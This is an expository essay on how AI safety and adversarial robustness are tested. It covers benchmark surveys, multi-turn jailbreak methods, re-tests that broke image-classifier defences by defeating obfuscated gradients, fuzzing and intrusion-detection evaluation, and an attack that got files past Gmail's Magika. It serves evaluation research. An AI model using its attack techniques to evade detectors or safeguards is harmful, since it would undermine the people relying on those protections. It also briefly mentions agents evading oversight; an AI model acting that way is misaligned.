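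Researchers could also produce test items for bias in bulk. HolisticBias combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptions of people to make 459,800 test cases, and 16 of the 33 bias datasets in the review use templates. This is another reason not to treat question counts as a measure of effort. Other shortcuts spread later. Language models wrote all the prompts in 21 of the 102 datasets released from 2023 onwards. In 2024, 34 of 59 new datasets reused some or all of their material from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. Röttger and colleagues read this reuse as a sign that the field was maturing, but it also saves work.

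People wrote about half of the 144 datasets by hand, but the writers were mostly the researchers themselves. Very few datasets record people using a chatbot naturally. The review covers only open text datasets and excludes tests of code-writing models, so it would miss much of the work on hacking.

Röttger and colleagues also examined the release documents of 29 leading models from mid-2024 and found numerical safety results for 16. Eleven of the 16 relied at least partly on undisclosed proprietary data, which public counts omit.

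### Where multi-turn attacks fit

Most benchmarks test single messages, but researchers have also studied longer attacks. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to August 2026 for their survey, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), and found 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods. A second reviewer independently agreed with the classification of 40 of them, a check that the review of 210 benchmarks lacks.

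They also examined eleven earlier surveys, benchmarks and frameworks. These rarely treated multi-turn jailbreaks as a separate threat, and usually described them as a type of prompt-based attack or an extension of single-turn jailbreaks. None took the whole exchange as its unit of analysis. Five used the prompt, alone or in combination, and others used units such as the system's life cycle or the guardrail. A survey that classifies attacks by prompt has no obvious place for one whose harmful purpose appears only across ten messages.

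Of the 45 attack methods in the survey, 44 run on templates, language models or other programs, and only one relies on human attackers. This fits the idea that researchers study a threat once they can automate it. But the ratio doesn't measure how often people attack models by hand, because the survey counts each method once no matter how often it is used, and people who improvise have no procedure to publish.

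Coverage is also uneven among the automated methods. Thirty-four stay within one line of conversation, while ten coordinate several conversations or branches. In their own experiments on multi-turn attacks, Li and colleagues tested only single-conversation mechanisms because, they report, they found no suitable implementations of the others.

### Does cost explain the pattern?

None of these surveys reports what the benchmarks cost to build or run. They can show that cheap formats are common, but not that builders chose them because they were cheap, though some of the researchers suggest this. The review of 210 benchmarks describes typical prompts as "optimized for ease of measurement", and Prandi and colleagues attribute the concentration on a few subjects to "historical concerns and methodological convenience". These interpretations are plausible and come from people who read many benchmarks,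 but neither team tested them.

The interviews discussed earlier, with five benchmark developers, give more direct evidence of developers' reasons, but none of the five worked on adversarial attacks. The interview invitation gave misinformation and hate speech as its examples of unsafe behaviour, which may have influenced who replied. When the developers mentioned cost, they were mostly explaining why they had not updated a benchmark, rather than how they chose which threat to test.

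The interviews also contain evidence against the idea that cost alone explains what benchmarks measure. The developer of a mental-health benchmark organised repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling with clinical experts, which he described as extremely hard to arrange. The industry participants whom Li and colleagues interviewed relied on private red teaming and user logs, which suggests that companies pay for expensive evidence when a decision depends on it.

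Secrecy could therefore explain much of the pattern in which subjects public benchmarks cover. A detailed test of CBRN knowledge can be dangerous to publish, whereas a test of stereotypes usually isn't. A laboratory might spend most of its budget on biological risks and still add nothing to a count of public benchmarks. Secrecy explains less well why so many published benchmarks use single messages.

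A survey that pools benchmarks from many years will also include more tests of old threats than of new ones, regardless of how easy each test is to automate, because researchers have had longer to study the old threats. Researchers were studying gender bias in language models by 2018, years before ChatGPT made jailbreaks a public concern. Nobody could build a realistic test of an agent evading oversight until capable agents existed.

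Law may have influenced what some benchmarks measure. BBQ is organised around nine protected characteristics, a concept from anti-discrimination law that gave its builders a ready-made list of what to test. The Code of Practice came out after all six benchmarks in *Bench-2-CoP*, so their builders could not have designed them for its categories. The Code may since have prompted new tests, including the collection by Emmerson and colleagues, who organised their dashboard around it.

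Unclear definitions only partly explain why some threats are rarely tested. There may be few tests for loss of control because it is hard to say what it would look like in one. But mental health has benchmarks, even though clinicians also struggle to agree on what counts as harm in a conversation about it. And the questions in *Bench-2-CoP* hardly touch on hacking, although a tester can often establish objectively whether a simulated break-in succeeded.

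Nearly every subject these benchmarks cover can be tested in a format that is easy to automate, so ease of automation does not readily explain the choice of subjects. Emmerson and colleagues, for example, include a multiple-choice test of knowledge about weapons, which a program can score as easily as a history exam. Ease of automation is a more persuasive explanation for the choice of format. Builders keep choosing fixed items and single exchanges across subjects as different as bias and jailbreaks, and a conversation that changes with the model's replies takes more work to run and judge on any subject. But habit could have the same effect, since the field inherited fixed test sets from older benchmarks of model capabilities.

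To separate these explanations, a survey would need to record what each benchmark cost to build and run, when it appeared, who paid for it, and how well independent raters agreed on what counts as a failure. Researchers could then compare threats of similar age and clarity whose benchmarks differ in cost. They could also study cases where testing became cheaper, as when AgentDojo provided a free environment for testing prompt injection in 2024. If cost matters, tests of prompt injection should have multiplied faster after that than tests of equally prominent threats that still lacked such a tool. This comparison could mislead, because people also build tools for threats that are already attracting attention. To study the effect of regulation, researchers could compare risks that the Code names with similar risks that it omits, before and after July 2025.

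Secrecy is harder to study from outside. A regulator or auditor could publish how many private tests companies run for each threat and how much they spend on them, without revealing the contents. If companies spend heavily on skilled attackers and long exchanges, the public counts are a poor guide to what gets measured. But if the private tests are also mostly fixed lists of single prompts, secrecy could not explain the format, and cost would be a more likely explanation. Interviewers could also ask builders which tests they planned and then dropped, and why, since a survey of published benchmarks cannot include those.

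## The record of defences for image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Finding out how far an easily automated test misleads requires running a stronger test on the same system, which a survey that counts benchmarks doesn't do. In three studies between 2017 and 2020, researchers re-tested 32 published defences for image classifiers this way and got past 30 of them, at least in part.

### Small changes to pixels

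An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as trucks or cats. An adversarial example is an input designed to make the classifier choose the wrong class. Most research has focused on a narrower case, in which the attacker takes a picture that the classifier gets right and changes the pixels so slightly that a person would still give it the same label.

A norm measures the size of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two pictures, and L0 counts the pixels that differ. The standard threat model gives the attacker white-box access and sets a limit ε on one of these norms. The attacker's problem is then to

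maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where *x* is the original picture, *y* is its correct label, δ is the change, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the correct label. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each may move by up to eight steps.

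The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value, showing which way to change it to raise the loss. PGD moves every value a small step in that direction, pulls back any that has moved by more than ε, and repeats:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ₖ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₖ, *y*))).

Here α is the step size and Proj is the projection step. Croce and Hein (2020) write in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD became the most popular test because it needs little computation and works well in many cases.

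Testing under this threat model takes little time or effort because gradient-based methods find attacks quickly and scoring needs no human judgement. The allowed changes to an image are too small to change its correct label, so a program can compute robust accuracy by checking whether the classifier still gives that label.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, and some researchers were trying to detect and reject such examples instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. Six of the ten were significantly less effective than their developers had believed, even against the first attack, a strong standard one that took no account of the detectors.

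They then designed an attack for each detector that had to fool both it and the classifier. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One detector relied on the fact that MNIST images almost always have black borders, which standard attacks changed slightly. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border pixels unchanged.

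Another detector, which reads the classifier's internal layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples from two weak attacks. Against the stronger standard attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. An attack designed for this detector defeated it completely.

The most resistant detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged pictures for which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They traced the failure to their attack's loss, which varied too much in scale for gradient descent to work. With a new loss, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. Had they stopped after the first attempt, they would have published a robustness figure that was far too high, even though they had used an adaptive attack.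 They still considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, because on CIFAR-10 they needed changes about five times larger to evade it, though these were still invisible.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

A defence can defeat PGD without making the classifier robust. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a defence rounds each one to the nearest tenth before passing it to the classifier. PGD finds the slope for a pixel with the value 0.62 by calculating how the loss would change if the value rose very slightly, say to 0.6201. Both values round to 0.6, so the loss doesn't change and the slope is zero. The same happens at almost every other pixel, so PGD has no direction to move in and returns the original picture. The tester records this as a success for the defence.

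But the attacker may change each value by 0.031 (8/255), which is enough to raise 0.62 to 0.651, which rounds to 0.7. If pixel values are evenly spread, about 62% of them are close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it. Pictures that fool the classifier are therefore probably still within the limit, and the defence has only removed the slopes an attacker would use to find them. An attacker can approximate these slopes well by computing them as if there were no rounding, while still applying the rounding when checking the result.

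Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and found two other ways defences cause it. Some defences change the picture at random before classifying it, so a slope computed for one random change is a poor guide to the next. The attacker can average the slopes over many random changes. Other defences pass the picture through such a long chain of calculations that the slopes shrink towards zero or become enormous. The attacker can then rewrite the problem in terms of other variables.

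Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without offering a mathematical proof. Seven hid their gradients. The team broke six of these completely and one partly, while keeping to the threat model in each paper.

The other two used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. The stronger one, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attacks did not disprove its developers' claims.

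A defence's own published results often show signs that it hides gradients. One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, converts each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. When it was combined with adversarial training, its reported robust accuracy was 80% against a white-box attack but only 67% against a black-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack must have been weak. A stronger white-box attack reduced the accuracy to 30%, less than adversarial training achieved alone.

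### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and got past every one. The developers of twelve of the thirteen confirmed the results, and those of the other did not reply.

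Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so they are not a random sample. But they published the results for every defence they had initially selected, which rules out reporting only the successful attacks.

The table gives the robust accuracy of some defences in the 2018 and 2020 studies. The datasets and limits differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

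| Study | Defence | Original test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Input transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| 2018 | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| 2018 | PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| 2018 | Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| 2020 | Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| 2020 | *k*-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| 2020 | Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
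| 2020 | Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| 2020 | Asymmetrical adversarial training (generative version) | 55% | 37% |

*k*-Winners-Take-All was designed to hide gradients. Each layer of the network keeps only its *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can change which values are kept. This makes the loss so jagged that its gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near each picture. The defence had also undone the benefit of adversarial training, probably because the developers' attack was too weak to generate useful training examples.

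The original evaluation of the error-correcting defence contained an impossible result. It reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn every picture into the same grey square. A classifier must give identical images the same label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy on these squares can't exceed 10%. The defence's developers cited the graph containing this result as evidence that the defence did not hide gradients.

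Some of the original errors came from using too little computation. The original evaluation of the ensemble defence ran PGD for only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, and with 250 steps to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding a different one brought it to zero. The developers of random resizing and padding had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried one out in their 2018 study by averaging over the random changes.

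Other errors took expertise to notice. Tramèr and colleagues initially thought the developers of asymmetrical adversarial training had "done everything right". This defence has a separate detector for each class, and an attacker has to fool only the detector for the class the classifier picks. The developers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes, which wasted much of the permitted change to the image. In their re-test, Tramèr and colleagues corrected the attack's loss function and needed no new technique. They conclude that, for the thirteen defences in general, the necessary tools already existed but developers had not adapted them properly.

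Programs find small pixel changes far better than people do, and the re-testers used programs too, so automation alone was not the problem. The re-testers worked out why a standard program failed against a particular defence and gave the program a better objective. This took skilled people's time, which is expensive even when the computing is cheap.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein tried to remove the need for this expertise by building AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that requires no tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD, the third searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the model misclassify it, and the fourth is a black-box attack that doesn't use gradients. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for thirteen models the drop was more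 than ten percentage points.

AutoAttack improves on ordinary PGD partly by adjusting its own step size and partly by using a different loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, has a gradient that shrinks towards zero as the classifier's confidence in the correct label approaches 100%. If a developer multiplies all the classifier's internal scores by 1,000, it makes exactly the same decisions but with much greater confidence. The computer may then round the gradient to zero, and PGD stops working. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 model: ordinary PGD was ineffective until they divided the scores by a constant. Their alternative loss is

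−(*z*ᵧ − max *z*ᵢ) / (*z*₍₁₎ − *z*₍₃₎),

where *z*ᵧ is the score of the correct class, max *z*ᵢ is the highest score among the other classes, and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, and they run the tests themselves instead of relying on developers' figures. In a 2021 version, the best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the strongest attack known. This is the best case for standardization, since a fixed test came within 0.02 percentage points of one that needed more computation. But the model's own developers ran the stronger test, which added one more gradient-based attack to AutoAttack, and a determined outsider might have found more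 adversarial examples.

The leaderboard is reliable partly because it excludes defences that the standard attacks can't test properly. Its rules bar classifiers that have generally zero gradients, make random choices, or solve an optimization problem for each picture. Croce and colleagues explain that each such defence needs its own time-consuming attack, and they acknowledge that leaving these defences out could bias the leaderboard. They also argue that these designs usually obstruct attacks without adding much robustness, which fits the results of the re-tests. Here the time needed for testing did determine what got measured, and the organizers had a good reason for this.

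Evaluators still need adaptive attacks alongside AutoAttack. Croce and Hein had tested it on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. On two of them it succeeded only partly, while the tailored attacks succeeded completely. It also can't be applied directly to many other defences, including detectors. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool will ever be enough, because for any given attack somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. As a similar precaution, AutoAttack flags results that look unreliable, and the RobustBench leaderboard accepts outside attacks and lists the lowest accuracy that anybody has found. *VanillaBench* (2026) says RobustBench is still the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness.

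### A threat model chosen for ease of testing

All these re-tests corrected weak attacks within a threat model, but even a perfect attack could not show that the threat model itself was right. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that it was wrong, at least for work that claimed to improve security. They found more than fifty papers that used roughly the standard rules, but they looked for a real product or system that an attacker could harm only by making an undetectable change to a given picture and could not find one.

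The usual example was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the video heavily, because viewers want the stream to continue and will tolerate the cropping. Spammers create their images from scratch, so they don't need to stay close to an original. The norm used to measure the size of a change is also a poor measure of what people notice, since shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is hardly visible but usually counts as a large change.

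Gilmer and colleagues tested the best MNIST defence of the time, a model by Madry and colleagues that nobody had broken under the L∞ limit. When they changed only the background around each digit, the model's accuracy fell to 0%, although a person could still read the digits. They also drew a straight line across the image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model and took a median of six attempts to cause an error. Handwritten digits are far from a deployed security system, but the experiment shows that a model can score well under one limit and still fail completely against a crude attack outside it.

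Gilmer and colleagues also give unusually direct evidence of why researchers adopted these rules. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to introduce the norm-bounded test in an earlier paper. They explain that the test was meant as a toy problem "where evaluation would be easy" and that its creators hoped solutions would carry over to other problems. Surveys of benchmarks can only infer that convenience influenced the choice of format, but Goodfellow helped to make that choice and confirms it.

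There is a good argument for starting with the toy problem of small changes. An attacker allowed to make large changes can also make small ones, so a classifier that fails against small changes will also fail against large ones, provided the attacker knows as much about the model. A field that can't solve the simple problem is therefore unlikely to solve the realistic one. Croce and colleagues similarly describe robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. Goodfellow writes in a footnote to the 2018 paper that research on small changes can be useful basic science with later benefits for security. Even the best CIFAR-10 model of 2021 failed on a third of the pictures, which supports using the problem as a first test.

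However, success on the simple problem need not carry over to others. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best solutions essentially trained directly for the norm limit and did not seem to help under other threat models. Many defences also made more mistakes on ordinary pictures, which helps an attacker who submits unaltered pictures until one gets through. *VanillaBench* finds that newer robust models have narrowed this accuracy gap, but it remains substantial, especially on harder datasets. Goodfellow partly disagreed with his co-authors about how much weight to give these ordinary mistakes. In his view, an error that an attacker can find and repeat reliably may matter more than a higher overall error rate, and the right balance depends on how often attackers are present.

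## What computer security learned from testing its own defences

The researchers who broke image-classifier defences began by studying how each one worked. Cryptographers have long assumed that attackers will do the same. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Kerckhoffs's principle confines secrecy to something small and easy to change. An army can replace a stolen key much faster than a cipher whose design has leaked.

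Modern cryptographic definitions of security also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. In a typical definition, the attacker submits two messages, receives the encryption of one of them, picked by a coin toss, and guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if every attacker whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length *n* satisfies

|Pr[correct guess] − 1/2| < 1/*n*^*c*

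for every constant *c*, once *n* is large enough. Nobody can test every attacker, so cryptographers prove that any successful one would also give them a way to solve a mathematical problem they believe to be hard. The guarantee fails if that belief is wrong, or if the attacker learns something the definition leaves out, such as how long the device takes to encrypt.

Most security products have no such proof, because nobody has a mathematical definition of malicious network traffic, just as there is none for a harmful AI answer. Testers have to attack a detector to find out whether it works, and they face much the same limits on time and money as AI testers.

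### The DARPA intrusion data

An intrusion detection system monitors a network or computer and raises an alarm when it detects signs of an attack. In 1998 and 1999 MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared several such systems for DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had funded the systems. Recordings of real traffic would have exposed private and sensitive information, so the laboratory simulated an Air Force base and generated the ordinary traffic and the attacks. It adapted most of the attacks from existing scripts and programs.

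In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh (2000) criticised almost every part of this design, mainly as it stood in 1998. The laboratory had put about 300 attacks into ten weeks of data, including 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine and 64 probes, which look for weaknesses. In real networks probes were by far the most common attack, so an overall detection rate for this mixture was unlikely to match performance in the field. Most of the attacks in the test data also targeted three machines. A participant could have reduced false alarms by ignoring the rest of the network, although McHugh accused nobody of doing so.

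The ordinary traffic was a more serious problem because it determined the number of false alarms. Faulty software on real networks produces a lot of junk traffic that looks like an attack, and McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had included any. The laboratory also hadn't published evidence that detectors raised false alarms as often on simulated traffic as on real traffic. On the four days that McHugh checked, the simulated base averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, though it supposedly had hundreds of workstations. One university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500 kilobits per second. The laboratory reported false alarms per day, and at realistic traffic levels the same detector might have raised ten to a hundred times as many.

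Even a false alarm rate that sounds low can make a detector useless. DARPA's goal was 0.1%. McHugh imagines a detector that catches every intrusion and makes a million decisions, of which 20 involve real intrusions. At DARPA's target rate, it raises 20 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 2% of its alarms are real. DARPA also hadn't specified whether the 0.1% was a percentage of packets, connections or something else, and the goal means something different in each case. Jailbreak success rates are ambiguous in the same way when testers don't say whether they counted attempts or goals.

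McHugh's critique leaves open whether the results were too favourable overall. The light traffic probably made the detectors look better than they were, but some missed attacks only because their developers had been told to work on new methods instead of covering every known attack. The finding that the systems were very poor at detecting new attacks hardly depended on the simulated traffic. McHugh also called the project the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison, and reported that several researchers credited it with much of their progress. He thought many of the faults might have been avoided with enough money for pilot studies and data validation.

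Researchers went on using the data long after this critique. The KDD Cup 1999 dataset came from the 1998 evaluation, and in 2009 other researchers released NSL-KDD, a version without its many duplicate records. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (2024) cites a count of 39 studies of machine-learning detectors from 2017 to 2020, 66% of which used one or both datasets. *Impacts of Data Preprocessing and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) still tested detectors on KDD Cup 1999, along with a newer dataset, and described both as realistic.

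Their use may now be declining. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) found only three uses of NSL-KDD and one of KDD Cup 1999 in its sample of recent research. In most of the papers, researchers had collected their own data, but most of these datasets were not public. Data collected for one study may be more realistic, but other researchers can't use it to check or compare results unless it is public.

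### Fuzzing

A fuzzer is a program that looks for bugs by running other software on huge numbers of generated inputs. It starts from a few sample files, called seeds, changes them at random and watches for crashes. Many fuzzers also keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and change it further. Fuzzing is easy to automate and works very well. Google runs it continuously on more than 1,200 open-source projects.

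It is hard to show that one fuzzer is better than another. Klees, Ruef and colleagues reviewed 32 papers in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) and found that every evaluation lacked something important. They then used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare AFL, a popular fuzzer, with AFLFast, an improved version, to see whether these omissions could change the results.

The number of runs, their length and the choice of seed file could each change the result of a comparison between fuzzers. Nearly three-fifths of the papers seemed to compare single runs. On a program called nm, one run of AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800, but the medians over 30 runs were 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast. With a different seed, AFL was ahead on nm after six hours and behind after 24. Starting from an empty file, AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing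 inputs in nm, but starting from a small ordinary file there was almost no difference between the two, with 24 for AFLFast and 23 for AFL.

The most striking error came from automatic scoring. Thousands of inputs can trigger the same bug, so researchers used quick rules to remove duplicates. In one program, the rule built into AFL counted 57,142 "unique" crashing inputs. Klees and colleagues applied the developers' later repairs one at a time and found that nine patches fixed all of them. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes than AFL, but was only slightly more likely than AFL to find more bugs. Another common rule came closer to the true count but sometimes merged different bugs, which could hide real discoveries.

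Klees and colleagues recommended at least 24 hours per run, many repetitions, statistical tests and a count of actual bugs. Running two fuzzers 30 times each on a single program, for 24 hours per run, takes 1,440 hours of processor time, and sorting the crashes by the bug that caused them can take skilled people a long time. Three years later, *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) found that none of the evaluations it listed used 30 runs.

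Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, examined 150 papers published from 2018 to 2023. Long runs had become common, with 56% reporting at least one 24-hour experiment. But 63% used no statistical test, and 15% used the standard test with five or fewer runs per fuzzer. With three runs each, that test can't show a significant difference at the usual 5% level, even if every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other. Two of the 20 possible orderings of the six results separate the fuzzers completely, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 10%.

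Researchers also kept using a poor benchmark, LAVA-M, so that they could compare their results with earlier work. Its programs contain artificially inserted bugs that fuzzers find easily and that don't resemble real bugs. It appeared in 17% of the papers, and the more recent ones often used it only for this comparison.

Many papers also listed vulnerabilities found in real software. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 of these and found that developers had fixed or acknowledged 43%. Another 26% were still confidential, so the true share could be higher. If those are excluded, the share is 58%. One bug that the software's maintainers never acknowledged had received six separate vulnerability numbers.

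The team also tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims of any. One fuzzer reportedly reached 16% to 33% more code than a rival, but in the team's re-test it reached 2% to 12% less, perhaps because the original comparison used an old version of the rival. The team chose papers that had caught its attention during the review, so these eight don't show how often such problems occur. Neither this team nor Klees and colleagues asked researchers why their testing wasn't more thorough, so cost is only a plausible explanation.

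### What real attackers do

Kerckhoffs's principle can make a test harsher than reality. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that people who attack machine-learning systems use simple tactics, and that companies therefore give low priority to defences against sophisticated ones. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company's detector for phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the others used decades-old tricks.

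This evidence would miss any page that fooled the detector completely, because it covers only pages the detector was unsure about. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

They also examined how researchers measure the resources an attacker needs. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 concerned attacks on machine learning. Only three of those gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Researchers usually counted queries to the model instead, which can be a poor substitute. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed the fewest queries, 320, but was the last to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise.

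For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about who can access their models and data. Each of the six attack types that researchers study most was possible in some of these systems. But researchers often assumed that attackers could alter more training data, or send more queries, than was realistic. The team recruited respondents through personal contacts, social media and online communities. The survey mainly measured whether attacks were possible, not how often they happened.

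Whether a defence is worth its price depends on how often attacks happen. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate when a company should accept a less accurate model in exchange for robustness. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model makes no more mistakes on attacks than on other inputs, and that all mistakes cost the same. The robust model is then worthwhile only if

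*z* < *A* · *p*.

If a company's model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the company should give up less than one percentage point of accuracy for robustness. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build robust models, especially as training them costs more. They acknowledge that a successful attack can cost far more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs 100 times as much, the company in this example could accept losing almost 48 points of accuracy, ignoring training costs.

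### Testing with gradients anyway

Attackers may avoid gradients only because something easier works, and that can change. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which gradients were probably easier. Gmail uses a small model called Magika to identify the type of each attached file and send it to the right specialised scanner. An attacker who fools Magika doesn't have to fool that scanner. Google had published the version of Magika that Gmail used, so the researchers had white-box access to part of a working security system. With Google's permission, they adapted GCG, the attack on language models described earlier, and fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing just 13 bytes of a file. They also got test samples past the whole Gmail system.

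The researchers then helped Google deploy a better-protected version, which keeps a few secrets from the attacker, as a cipher keeps its key. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded against this version 20% of the time. The two figures assume different levels of access, and a real attacker could change more than 50 bytes, because the altered file doesn't have to look convincing to a person. The researchers wanted to make attacks hard enough that Magika would no longer be the weakest part of the system.

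Network intrusion detectors are harder to attack this way. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) review attacks published since 2022 and point out that outsiders normally can't see a detector's gradients or decisions. In their experiments, regular retraining on new data also made gradient attacks less effective. A public chatbot's decisions aren't hidden, because anyone can send it a message and read the answer.

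The same researchers nevertheless used gradient-based attacks in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), reasoning that a detector that resists an attacker with full access should also resist weaker ones. They tested about 2,200 configurations and found that a small network with few inputs resisted attack better than larger networks with adversarial training. At the largest permitted change, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time on the small network and more than 50% of the time on the larger ones.

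That reasoning holds only if the attack is close to the worst case. The study used PGD and two similar attacks from a standard software library. It attributes part of the small network's advantage to gradient masking, another name for the hidden gradients that Athalye and colleagues found in image-classifier defences. The small network may still be more robust, but the experiments can't distinguish real robustness from a failure of the attack.

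### Scanning, penetration testing and bug bounties

Companies that protect ordinary computer systems combine several kinds of test, partly because the ones that are easy to automate miss so much. A vulnerability scanner, for example, is a program that can check thousands of machines every night against a list of known flaws, such as outdated software or default passwords. A clean scan means that the scanner found none of the listed flaws on those machines on that date, but it provides little evidence about other flaws.

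In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to break into its systems within agreed limits, often over a week or two. The specialists can combine weaknesses that look minor on their own. A scanner might report separately that a test server is open to the internet and that several machines share a password, but miss that an attacker could use both to reach the payroll database. If the specialists fail, the company has learned that this team couldn't get in with the time and access it had. A more skilled team, or the same team with another month, might have succeeded.

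A bug bounty offers outsiders a reward for each valid flaw they report, and some AI companies now run bounties for jailbreaks. The company pays for results rather than time, and it reaches people it would never have thought to hire. It still has to pay staff to sort through reports, many of which may be worthless. A bounty that draws few valid reports is hard to interpret, because the system may be secure, the reward may be too small, or someone may have found a flaw and kept it secret. A lack of valid reports is stronger evidence of security if the company can show that many skilled people tried and that the reward was large enough to be worth their time.

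None of these methods certifies that a system is secure, and a sensible company doesn't average their results into one score, because many clean scans don't offset one successful break-in. AI developers could do the same by using fixed prompts as their nightly scan, hiring skilled attackers before important releases, and reporting the results separately.

### Where the analogy fails

Security teams can often repair software one flaw at a time. The nine patches in the fuzzing study stopped 57,142 different inputs from crashing the program. Once a developer has correctly fixed a bug, an attacker can no longer exploit it with the same input, and other developers can read the changed code to see why, so a penetration test can be valuable even if it finds only a few flaws. Repairs can be incomplete, and maintainers sometimes ignore reports, but the developer usually has a specific fault to correct.

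A model has no equivalent line of code to correct. Developers can train it to refuse a particular jailbreak, but this changes the probability of many answers at once, and a rephrased version may still work. The improvement to Magika reduced the attacker's success rate without eliminating the weakness. If each altered file still had an independent 20% chance of getting past it, an attacker with ten files would have an 89% chance of getting at least one through.

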